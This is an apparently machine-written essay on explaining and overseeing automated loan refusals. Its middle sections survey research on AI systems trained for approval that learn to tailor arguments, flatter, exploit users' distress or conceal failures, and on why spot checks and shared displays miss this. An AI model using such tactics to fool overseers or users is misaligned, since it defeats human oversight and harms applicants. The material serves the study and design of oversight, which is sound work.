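The EU judges instead required the firm to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement. The Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

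That suggestion would make a difference for the applicant who was refused a loan. Suppose her whole score is the 9.5 points from the factors already described, and the bank refuses anyone with 6 or more. Correcting the false credit-use figure alone would lower her score to 5.5, and she would get the loan. Removing only the late payments would leave 6.5, and removing only the recent inquiries would leave 7, so the bank would still refuse her. The method that left credit use out of the notice therefore named two factors that would not have changed the decision individually. An explanation based on what would have changed the decision would have directed her to the error. However, the judges did not specify which changes to report, so a bank could still omit the useful one.

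A person may understand an explanation without being able to verify it. The expert's package would have let a mathematician check the firm's account, but would have helped few other people. A short explanation is easier to follow, but the applicant has to trust that it is true. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly addressed this problem when it considered trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold protected information must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. The regulator or court can therefore receive more detail about a decision than the person affected by it.

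The GDPR right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might argue that it doesn't apply when a loan officer confirms a refusal. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The right may therefore still apply when an officer confirms nearly every recommendation.

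### The average reader and the intended recipient

The Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires an explanation that lets "the data subject" understand which data the firm used. "The data subject" could mean the particular woman in the case, but the judges did not ask how much mathematics she knew before they rejected a bare formula. The EU data protection regulators' transparency guidelines, revised in 2018, are more explicit. They treat information as intelligible if an average member of the intended audience would understand it. The guidelines advise organizations to use what they know about that audience, and suggest reader panels and readability tests when organizations are unsure.

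This is close to the reasonable-person test, and a bank can apply it before sending any notices. It could show a draft to 100 past applicants and ask each which entry in the file they would check first. If 80 chose the right one, the notice would probably suit the average reader, but the other 20 would still not know which entry to check. Some of them might need larger print or another language, and making the notice clearer for the average reader would not help them. The result also depends on whom the bank includes in the audience. The GDPR requires particular care with information addressed to children.

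The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four voluntary principles for explainable AI in 2021. One is that an explanation should be meaningful, or understandable to its intended recipients. NIST's researchers noted that whether people understand an explanation depends on what they already know and can change as they gain experience. Another principle is that the explanation should accurately reflect how the system reached its output. The principles set no minimum share of recipients who must understand the explanation.

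### Standard forms for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach its qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them.

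One of the regulation's sample forms lists common reasons with boxes to tick. A shared list makes notices easier to compare and check, but it can conflict with the duty to be specific. The form has boxes for late payments and for the number of recent inquiries, but none for heavy use of existing credit. The closest is "excessive obligations in relation to income", which is a different problem, because a person with a high income can use nearly all of a small credit limit without owing much compared with what she earns. Under the regulation, ticking the nearest box is not enough if the real reason is missing from the form, so the bank would have to write that reason in.

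The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this rule to complex algorithms and AI in guidance from 2022 and 2023. The bureau can withdraw guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute, which only Congress can repeal.

American law requires a bank to give the principal reasons for a refusal, whereas the European judges suggested describing what would have changed it. By following both, a bank could send the same applicant two accurate letters that name different factors. A bank that operates in both places therefore has to specify in its acceptance standard whether an explanation must state what led to the refusal or what would have changed it.

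### Like cases and a shared acceptance standard

These laws require explanations, but they do not directly settle whether two overseers in the same bank may apply different acceptance standards. An argument from equal treatment says that they may not:

1. When an officer approves a refusal, the applicant bears the consequences.
2. Applicants whose cases are alike in every relevant respect should get the same decision.
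3. It is not a relevant respect which officer happens to handle the file.
4. If officers apply different acceptance standards, two such applicants can get different decisions because different officers handled their files.
5. The bank should therefore hold all its officers to the same acceptance standard.

The first premise limits the argument. A user who approves an AI agent's purchases with her own money bears most of the consequences, so she can be as strict or as lenient as she likes, much as a patient can choose which risks to take. The argument does apply if the agent sends messages to other people or spends an employer's money.

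One objection to the third premise is that a more experienced officer should have more discretion. The officer who knows about the supplier that reports debts twice, for example, has good grounds to be stricter than her colleagues. But the rejection is justified by a fact about the file. If the bank adds that fact to everyone's standard, applicants will benefit from her knowledge whoever handles their case. Until it does, she needs a way to refer such files to someone else.

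The fourth premise covers only one cause of unequal decisions. Officers given the same rule will still make mistakes and differ in strictness. The argument also does not show which standard the bank should choose.

Officers can apply the same standard without all seeing the same screen. Different displays can lead to different decisions in like cases, because a display affects what an officer notices. But identical displays do not give every officer the same ability to apply the standard, since a blind officer, for example, cannot use a colour-coded chart. Article 16 of the AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to meet EU accessibility rules, which would make little sense if equal treatment always meant identical displays.

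The applicant can reasonably demand equally careful scrutiny from whichever officer gets the file. Suppose one officer catches eight out of ten false entries on the standard chart and another catches four. If the second officer catches eight with a written version, giving her that version makes the treatment of applicants more equal. If she catches only three, it makes their treatment less equal, even if she prefers it.

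The reply therefore depends on evidence that a different display helps. That evidence is easy to find for a blind officer but much harder for one who merely prefers text, because experiments on personalized tools have had weak results. A bank that departs from a common display should have to show that its officers catch at least as many errors without it, since applicants did not choose the risk and cannot see which screen an officer used.

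### Who answers for an omitted error

Suppose a personalized display leaves out the false credit-use figure and the officer confirms the refusal. She made the final decision, but blaming her would usually be unfair if she had no reason to know that anything was missing. Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the provider and the deployer, not on her. Her clicking "approve" is weak evidence of what she understood, much like a patient's signature on a consent form.

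Responsibility for the omission should depend on who controlled it. If the provider's adaptive software classified the officer as an expert and removed the figure, the provider has a case to answer, because its design prevented her from interpreting the output correctly. If the bank added the feature or ignored the provider's instructions, the bank does. If the officer set the filter herself, she knew she was hiding something and bears more of the responsibility, but the bank still has to explain why it let her hide an entry she needed to apply its standard. To tell these cases apart, the bank needs a record of what appeared on her screen and who changed it.

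Compensation is a further problem because someone who sues for negligence usually has to prove that the omission made a difference. The UK Supreme Court asked what Mrs Montgomery herself would have done if her doctor had told her about the risk, and concluded that she would probably have had a caesarean. If a court asked the same question about an officer who had caught only 40% of planted false figures in plain view, she would probably have missed this one even if the bank had shown it to her, and the applicant's claim could fail. Oddly, the worse the bank's officers were at checking, the harder it would be to hold the bank liable for hiding something from them.

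The test in *Canterbury* could avoid this problem. The American judges asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, partly because a patient's own answer after an injury is a guess influenced by hindsight. A loan officer's answer after a complaint would be just as unreliable. A court could instead ask whether a competent officer would have caught the error if the display had included it. The bank could then personalize an officer's screen without being able to cite her weaknesses in its defence.

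## Could a capable system exploit an overseer's quirks, and would a shared standard prevent it?

A record of what an officer saw can help settle who was responsible for a missed error, but only after the bank has refused the applicant. Most of the missed errors discussed so far were accidents caused by a lapse of attention or a badly chosen display, but an AI system could cause officers to miss errors regularly if its training rewarded it for getting approval. Suppose the bank's loan system writes its own explanations, and the bank retrains it each month to write more of the kind that officers accept. If one officer tends to approve any notice with plenty of figures in it, the system could learn to include more figures in the notices it sends her.

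### How training finds weak spots

A system can exploit individual overseers in this way only if training rewards approval, the overseers approve some flawed work, and the system has some sign of who is reading. It doesn't need to intend to deceive. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, so if one officer approves a certain kind of flawed explanation, training makes the system produce that kind more often for her.

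An invented example shows what the system gains by telling overseers apart. One officer passes 50% of flawed notices when they are full of figures and 10% when they are in confident, plain prose. For her colleague the rates are the other way round. A system that can't tell them apart gets 30% of flawed notices through with either style. One that can will use figures for the first officer and prose for the second, and get 50% through. In general:

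average of the highest approval rates for each overseer ≥ highest average approval rate for any one style

A system gains from knowing the overseer only if different formats work best on different people. A personalized tool needs the same differences to help overseers. Evidence that officers respond alike would weaken both the case for personalizing a display and the fear that a system could exploit it.

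*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can produce this kind of targeting. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use or theft. Some of them, whom the researchers called gameable, gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

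Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest appropriately. It identified them from their background descriptions, which hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. It also targeted them when the descriptions did not mark them as gullible, so any consistent difference between the two groups might be enough for targeting.

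Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) did not reveal the problem, because the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on them as before training. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data.

The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a flight-booking scenario it led to a subtler problem. Instead of falsely claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, as it had learned to do without the filter, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking.

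These experiments had no human users, and the researchers built in the vulnerability that the model found. The results show that a model can find a small exploitable group during training, but not how common such groups are among real overseers.

### Why a spot check can miss it

Suppose a tester examines how the system treats 30 randomly chosen users, and 2% of all users are vulnerable. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

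1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

More often than not, the tester would see only good behaviour. Raising the chance of including at least one vulnerable person to 95% would take 149 users. The tester would still have to examine that person's conversation closely, because an overall misbehaviour rate of 2% could mean that the system misbehaved every time with 2% of users and never with the others.

At a bank with 50 loan officers, 2% is one officer. A random sample of refusals might include only a few of hers, and an auditor who found errors in them would probably blame her before suspecting that the system had tailored its writing to her.

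### Arguments fitted to a person

People can change their decisions when a system fits its arguments to their lives. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. Participants then discussed the companies with an AI adviser and ranked them again. The adviser always argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant's own view.

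For half the participants, the adviser connected its arguments to details such as their job, income, household and values. Separately, it matched its conversational style to the personality of half the participants. The sequence of arguments and the facts about the companies stayed the same.

Of the participants who heard arguments fitted to their circumstances, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The first group also moved further towards the adviser's ranking. Matching the style had no reliable effect once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

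Rahman and colleagues found no detectable change in seven ratings of the adviser, including how correct and intelligent participants thought it was and how much they trusted it. Participants did report feeling more influenced (5.20 versus 4.46 on a seven-point scale), so they partly noticed what was happening and changed their rankings anyway. A bank that surveyed its officers about their trust in a tool could therefore miss a large change in their decisions.

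The experiment does not show that tailored arguments make people accept errors. The researchers chose companies that people could reasonably rank in any order, so participants lost little by changing their minds and were never wrong to do so. Tailored arguments also had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in each company. An officer who can check a figure against a bank statement has stronger grounds to resist a tailored argument than someone choosing among three sound investments.

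Other research has found that personalization adds little to persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that giving a model information about the user increased its persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by no more than one point with any method. Larger models and further training for persuasion made much more difference. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals personalized for the wrong person did worse than generic ones, so a system that misjudges its reader can lose influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also describes the findings on personalization as conflicting.

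The type of decision may explain some of the conflict. A person's job and income directly affect which investment suits them, but may matter much less to whether a political argument convinces them. A small average effect can also include large effects on a few people. If personalization moved 2% of people by 20 points and nobody else, the average effect would be 0.4 points, about what the political experiments found. Nothing suggests that the effect was this concentrated, but an average can't rule it out. For oversight, large effects on a few people matter more than the average effect, because each officer decides real cases.

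The political experiments also suggest a way to persuade people without knowing anything about them. The changes that made models most persuasive tended to make them pack more information into the conversation. Similarly, raters in the forecasting tournament gave higher marks to longer rationales that were hardly any more accurate. A system could sway most overseers at once by giving them longer, more detailed answers.

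### Using what people disclose

Some language models use personal information against people without being specially trained to do so. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, such as a $420 refund over a $150 voucher, when it had no sales goal. They then told the model, in an instruction hidden from the customer, to promote the other option. In each pair of test messages, one customer wrote that money was extremely tight and the other that it was not an issue.

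Fourteen of the models promoted the hidden goal. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1% of its replies. Twelve of the 14 used the customer's distress or money trouble to promote the goal. Among the nine open-source models, an openly worded instruction increased the use of a customer's money trouble as an argument by 10.4 percentage points more than it increased the use of the matching statement that money was no problem. For anxiety, the gap was 6.7 points.

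The instruction increased the assistants' use of a customer's claim to know the subject as an argument by 3.4 points more than it increased their use of the admission "I don't really understand how these things work." This is a reason not to assume that only inexperienced overseers are at risk. Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote and had no real customers, so they can't say how often the tactic works.

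A sales instruction differs from a reward for approval, but both give a system a goal that the reader doesn't share. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn individual preferences, but accepts that a model which learns a person's values and biases could use them to manipulate that person, and might gradually change what the person wants. If an oversight tool slowly changed what an officer considered a good explanation, the change would be particularly hard to detect, because she would still be approving notices that met her own standard.

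### Memory and flattery

A system that remembers its user may also become too agreeable, even if nobody gives it a goal. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot conversations from 38 US students. They then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without information from those conversations, and measured how often the models failed to point out that the person asking had done something wrong.

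Adding a short memory profile of the user increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable when it had the user's real conversations, but also when it had artificial ones, so part of the effect may come from long conversations in general.

In a larger test, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of personal information from that of longer context in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and counted how often 14 models endorsed a claim they should have corrected. A paragraph describing the user, placed just before the message, increased such agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. A description of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and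 mathematics slightly reduced the agreement.

The increase appeared in all 14 models but ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. It was almost the same for high-stakes claims as for medium-stakes ones. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. An officer who sounds impatient with objections might therefore get fewer of them, even though she may need them more than other officers do.

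Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that invented users reveal their preferences more clearly than real ones do, which probably exaggerates the effect. Jain and colleagues studied real people, but only 38 of them. Neither study shows whether the extra agreement would lead an overseer to approve more errors. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) offers indirect evidence that it might. In a simulation, users played by a language model learned facts less accurately from a personalized model than from an ordinary one.

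Because models differ, a bank can't assume memory is either safe or harmful. It could test its own tool by submitting the same flawed refusal with several officers' profiles and with none. If the tool points out the false credit-use figure when it has no profile but omits it when given the profile of an officer who cares mainly about late payments, the profile is causing the omission.

### Unequal answers

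Models can also give some people worse information because of who they appear to be. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B the same multiple-choice questions, either with a short biography of the person asking or with none. On questions about common misconceptions, all three were less accurate when the biography described someone with less education or a non-native English speaker than when there was no biography. On science questions the pattern was weaker, and for GPT-4 it was not statistically significant.

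Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% when the questions came without a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies contain stereotypes, which may have exaggerated the differences. The models they tested are also old now.

Newer studies suggest that the problem persists in some form but depends on how a person's background shows. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open-weight models writing requests that had the same meaning but varied in how fluent their English was. Less fluent requests got worse answers. Each extra point a request scored on a four-point scale for a feature such as organization or vocabulary raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Poor organization and limited vocabulary carried over into the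 answers, but spelling mistakes did not.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that stating an identity and showing it in one's writing can have opposite effects. Two models refused more requests when the user said he was Black. When the requests were written in African American or Singaporean English instead, the models refused almost none, though their answers on sensitive subjects were more negative. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) found that five models wrote answers about 45% longer when users gave any identity, whether patient, physician or researcher, but it did not check whether the longer answers were more accurate.

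None of these models was trying to win approval, so a system can treat people unequally without exploiting them. Two officers could ask the same question about a refusal and get explanations of different quality because one writes more fluently. The bank could prevent this by generating the basic explanation before the system receives any information about the officer, including anything she has written. It could not do the same for answers to follow-up questions.

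### Hiding the overseer from the system

If targeting depends on knowing who is reading, withholding that information should prevent it. Williams and colleagues make this point about the raters companies pay to train models. A model usually has no information about the rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters on average.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model through conversations with simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They rewarded the model based on the users' emotional reactions. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community decides whether they were at fault, and counted how often the model told people who were at fault that they were not.

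The result depended on whether the model could see what each user wanted during training.

| | Users' wishes hidden in training | Users' wishes stated in training |
|---|---|---|
| People at fault who want validation | Endorsed more often than before | Endorsed at least 96% of the time |
| Other people at fault | Also endorsed more often than before | Endorsed less often than before |

When the wishes were hidden, every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised the endorsement rate for people at fault by 3 to 4 percentage points. The original model's rate was 34%. Explicitly asking for honesty gave people almost no protection, as the rate rose by 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who made no request.

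The model began endorsing both innocent and guilty people more often, in effect becoming more lenient. It could still tell who was at fault, and it endorsed innocent people more often than guilty ones by at least as wide a margin as before on the researchers' measure. Common tests of flattery and empathy did not detect the change.

Hiding the users' wishes therefore replaced a severe problem for some people with a milder problem for everyone. A bank might prefer the milder problem because it is fairer and more likely to show up in a random sample of cases. But the bank would no longer have any officers who got candid treatment from the system and might notice what the others were missing.

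It is also hard to hide an overseer's traits from the system. In Zhang and colleagues' training, a user's first message gave only a weak indication of what the user wanted, but longer contact reveals more. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT 4.1 Mini inferred the political views of 71% of participants at least somewhat accurately from their conversations. In agentic interpretability, the proposal to have models explain themselves through dialogue, the model builds a picture of its user by design.

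### What a shared standard changes

An acceptance standard affects exploitation mainly by changing the rewards a system is trained on. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model without validation-seekers, its endorsement of people at fault stayed at its original level. If a shared standard led every officer to reject the same flawed notices, a system trained on their verdicts would have less to gain from writing them. But if officers sign the standard and apply it differently, their verdicts will still contain the same quirks for the system to learn.

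A shared standard can also contain a mistake, such as approving any notice that names the factors with the largest calculated shares. Training would then reward notices that meet the standard but omit the false credit-use figure. Unlike a personal quirk, this weakness could be exploited with every reader, so a system would learn to exploit it quickly even without any information about the officers.

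Rewarding correctness instead of approval makes a larger difference. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares training on an imperfect reward with training on correctness, using questions with known answers and programs that the researchers could test. Models trained on the imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models' output was wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers and working programs, evaluators' tendency to approve wrong output rose much less.

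Evaluators did not always prefer the truthful models. When answering the questions, these models often gave unconvincing explanations, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. An organization that chose its system by officers' approval might have rejected the more accurate one.

Most oversight involves judgments with no known correct answer, but parts of it can be checked without asking whether anyone finds an explanation convincing. For example, the bank can compare the credit-use figure with the lender's statement. Under a standard built on such checks, an officer's taste has little influence on what the system learns, whether the officer is careful or careless.

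### Three reviewers and one flaw

Standardizing could still make oversight worse overall if it led every reviewer to miss the same flaw. The invented figures below compare this danger with the danger of tailoring. Several reviewers examine the same case, and the flaw gets through only if all of them miss it.

With a shared tool, every reviewer misses a flaw 10% of the time because the tool's display hides it, and adding reviewers doesn't help because they all look at the same display. When the system tailors explanations to each reviewer, each one misses the flaw 40% of the time, independently of the others. With varied tools that the system cannot tailor, each reviewer misses it 10% of the time, also independently.

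| | One reviewer misses it | Two both miss it | Three all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tool | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Explanations tailored by the system | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| Varied tools the system cannot tailor | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

With one reviewer, tailoring is four times as bad as the shared tool. With two, the number that the EU's AI Act requires for some biometric matches, it is still worse. With three, tailoring does better than the shared tool, because the system has to succeed three separate times (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064). The two are equal when the chance t of fooling each of three reviewers satisfies

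t³ = 0.10, so t ≈ 0.46

Above about 46%, the shared tool is safer even with three reviewers. Varied tools do best with two or more reviewers, because they differ in ways the system doesn't control.

These results hold only if one rejection is enough to stop the case and reviewers don't influence one another. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. If each reviewer independently rejected 5% of sound notices, three reviewers together would stop about 14% of them.

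The most important assumption is that reviewers miss flaws independently, and a capable system is likely to violate it. Suppose that 5% of the time the system finds an explanation that fools all three reviewers, while each still misses 40% of flaws overall. All three would then miss the flaw about 9.8% of the time instead of 6.4%, which removes nearly all the advantage over the shared tool. Varied tools are vulnerable too, because if 1% of flaws escaped all of them for the same reason, the joint failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

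The 10% for the shared tool may also be too low, because it assumes flaws fall in the blind spot by accident. A system rewarded for approval could learn to put them there. If the shared tool then missed 40% of flaws, all three reviewers would miss them too, a far worse result than with tailoring.

The last two columns apply only when several people review the same case. If three loan officers divide up the refusals, each applicant has only one reviewer. The bank would then miss 40% of flaws with tailored explanations and 10% with either of the other arrangements, however many officers it employed.

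## How can a shared standard be combined with personal adjustment?

Only one officer reviews most loan refusals, so a bank can't count on a colleague to catch what she misses. The bank can try to help her with a tool that suits her while keeping the check the same for every applicant. Five designs do this by fixing some parts of the tool and letting others vary.

| Design | What stays the same | What varies | Main risk it reduces |
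|---|---|---|---|
| One record, individual views | Evidence and acceptance standard | Layout and wording | An auditor can't tell what evidence the officer had |
| Role-specific versions | The whole tool within one job | Display and advice between jobs | Overseers get a display meant for a different task |
| Settings the overseer controls | Evidence, acceptance standard and entries nobody can hide | Filters, order and format | The tool hides something without the overseer knowing |
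| Common display, individual training | Display and qualifying test | Training | The quality of a check depends on who does it |
| Different tools across a panel | Evidence and acceptance standard | The tool, drawn at random | Every reviewer misses the same flaw |

### One record with individual views

In this design the software stores one unchangeable record of each case and builds every overseer's view from it, as XstrAI does for its three audiences. An auditor can consult the same evidence whatever the officer's screen looked like. The bank has to store the record and check that each view represents it accurately, so the work grows with the number of views.

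In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how much it can help users to see a clearer view of an agent's record. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Magentic-UI normally shows its user a long list of steps with screenshots.

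In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants recognized 65% of wrong answers when the summary listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, compared with 39% when it showed a flowchart of the agent's steps. Each summary was used with different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect task difficulty. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Preferences varied widely, and each of the three summaries and the original list was at least one person's favourite and another's least favourite.

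For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full list of steps and linked each one to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used the original display for four answers and the redesigned one for the other four. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Original display | Redesigned display |
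|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster with the redesign but didn't find more of them. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%, because they rejected two fewer correct answers. They were also more confident about the errors they missed. The study was too small to rule out a real difference in detection, and it didn't test individual views because everyone used the same redesign.

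The redesign also repeated the agent's mistakes. If the agent had recorded a requirement as met when it wasn't, the display showed a green tick. A bank would have the same problem if it stored only the credit-use figure its system read. If the system misread the figure, every view built from the record would repeat the error, so the record also needs the lender's original statement.

### A version for each role

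A bank can write one version of the tool for loan officers and another for auditors. Gaube and colleagues recommend defining how overseers assess risk, reach decisions, document them and intervene. In a medical example, regulators follow formal procedures and legal mandates rather than clinical judgment, and they formally record their reasons.

Offering a few versions costs less than full personalization because the bank has fewer to test and maintain. It mainly helps people understand their job. In the 2025 workshops on AI grading, most participants began by regrading every test, and one of them told Faas and colleagues that the layout had brought back old marking habits. Two of the four groups designed versions without the button for accepting or rejecting each test, and one of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. The designs were paper prototypes, so nobody knows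 whether they would have improved error detection.

A role-specific version can't adjust for differences between people in the same job, so an experienced officer and a trainee would still get the same screen.

### Settings that the overseer controls

Settings such as filters, sort order and a choice between text and charts can handle some of those differences. The tool logs each change, so an auditor can later reconstruct the screen. The bank also decides which entries no setting can hide, much as MAHALO's designers suggested letting controllers adjust a few values within limits. The drawbacks are the extra records, the time officers spend on settings, and some loss of privacy from the logging.

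The workshop participants wanted sorting and filtering controls. They also wanted to see how confident the AI system was and which parts of a student's answer had decided the mark. But Faas and colleagues warn that too much freedom to adjust the tool can overload overseers or blur their role.

In a longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors at work for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. For roughly the last three weeks, the tutors could use a filter to choose which conversations to review by features such as length. They valued the filter because it let them concentrate on the more stimulating conversations.

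The researchers didn't measure whether the tutors caught more errors. A filter that makes the work more interesting could keep people attentive, but it could also remove dull conversations that contain errors. A bank could limit this risk by adding a random sample of cases that no filter can remove.

Many overseers may never change the settings. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one company, who use AI agents to write software. Some configured their agents in detail, and one kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others left the defaults in place.

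The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed its output afterwards, they relied on shortcuts:

- they assumed that the agent had followed its plan;
- they took passing tests as proof that the code was correct;
- they skimmed the code and the agent's explanations;
- they trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

These users were experienced and knew that agents make mistakes. A bank should therefore expect many officers to skim whatever default screen they get, and put the most important entries where a skimming reader will see them.

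Settings also can't resolve disagreement about what counts as an error. The tutors noticed they were giving contradictory feedback on the assistant and asked for a common standard, partly for fairness. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and show overseers where they differ, but that someone in the organization has to choose the standard and take responsibility for it.

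### A common display with individual training

A bank can give every officer the same display but adapt the training to each one. It plants faults in practice cases, finds out which kinds each officer misses, and trains her on those. Every officer must then pass the same test before approving refusals alone. Writing realistic faults and taking officers away from their work both cost money, but an applicant's outcome depends less on which officer handles the case.

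*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how such feedback might help. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent, which sometimes produced code with a planted fault that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such faults. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

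After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of hidden faults, up from 28%. They were no more likely than before to make extra checks, but their checks were more often relevant to the fault and they interpreted the results better. For instance, one fault made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

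The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it serves better as a reason to study repeated training than as a measure of how fast the effect of training wears off.

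Nuclear power offers a model for a recurring test. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the rules for licensed reactor operators in the United States, who must pass an operating test every year. They must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. A bank could similarly suspend an officer's right to approve refusals alone until she passes its test again.

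Part of the test should take place without the tool's advice, because an officer who passes only with that advice may have lost the ability to notice when it is wrong. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in doctors' effort might explain the drop.

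Training can't correct a fault in the common display. If the credit-use figure is missing from everyone's screen, even a well-trained officer may have no reason to look for it.

### Different tools across a panel

A bank can guard against that problem by sending a case to several reviewers who use different displays. Software draws the displays at random for each case, and a single rejection sends the refusal to a senior officer. Reviewers record their verdicts before discussing them because discussion can lead everyone to the same wrong answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns of this danger in panels of AI judges.

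Assigning displays at random adds variety without personalizing them, because the choice doesn't depend on who the reviewer is. A bank officer might get a chart on Monday and a written summary on Tuesday, and one of them may suit her badly. The purpose is to make reviewers' mistakes differ, even if no individual gets better at checking. If the bank chose each officer's display to suit her, two officers with similar habits would get similar displays and might miss the same things. Random assignment also makes it harder for an AI system to learn which display to exploit, provided it can't see which one was drawn.

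Three reviewers take about three times as long as one and raise more false alarms. The benefit depends on how independent their errors are, as the earlier calculation for three reviewers showed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine AI judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

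9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine language-model judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. With the same correlation, three reviewers would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. But people using different displays might make errors that are more alike or less alike than the models' errors.

A shared tool doesn't always make people's errors more alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, found that people who had AI help during the task were more accurate and had fewer errors in common than people who had none. Majority votes were 70.5% accurate without help, 5.1 percentage points below what independent errors would have produced, and 82.6% accurate with help, 2.3 points below. A bank should therefore measure how much its officers' errors overlap before paying for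 a panel.

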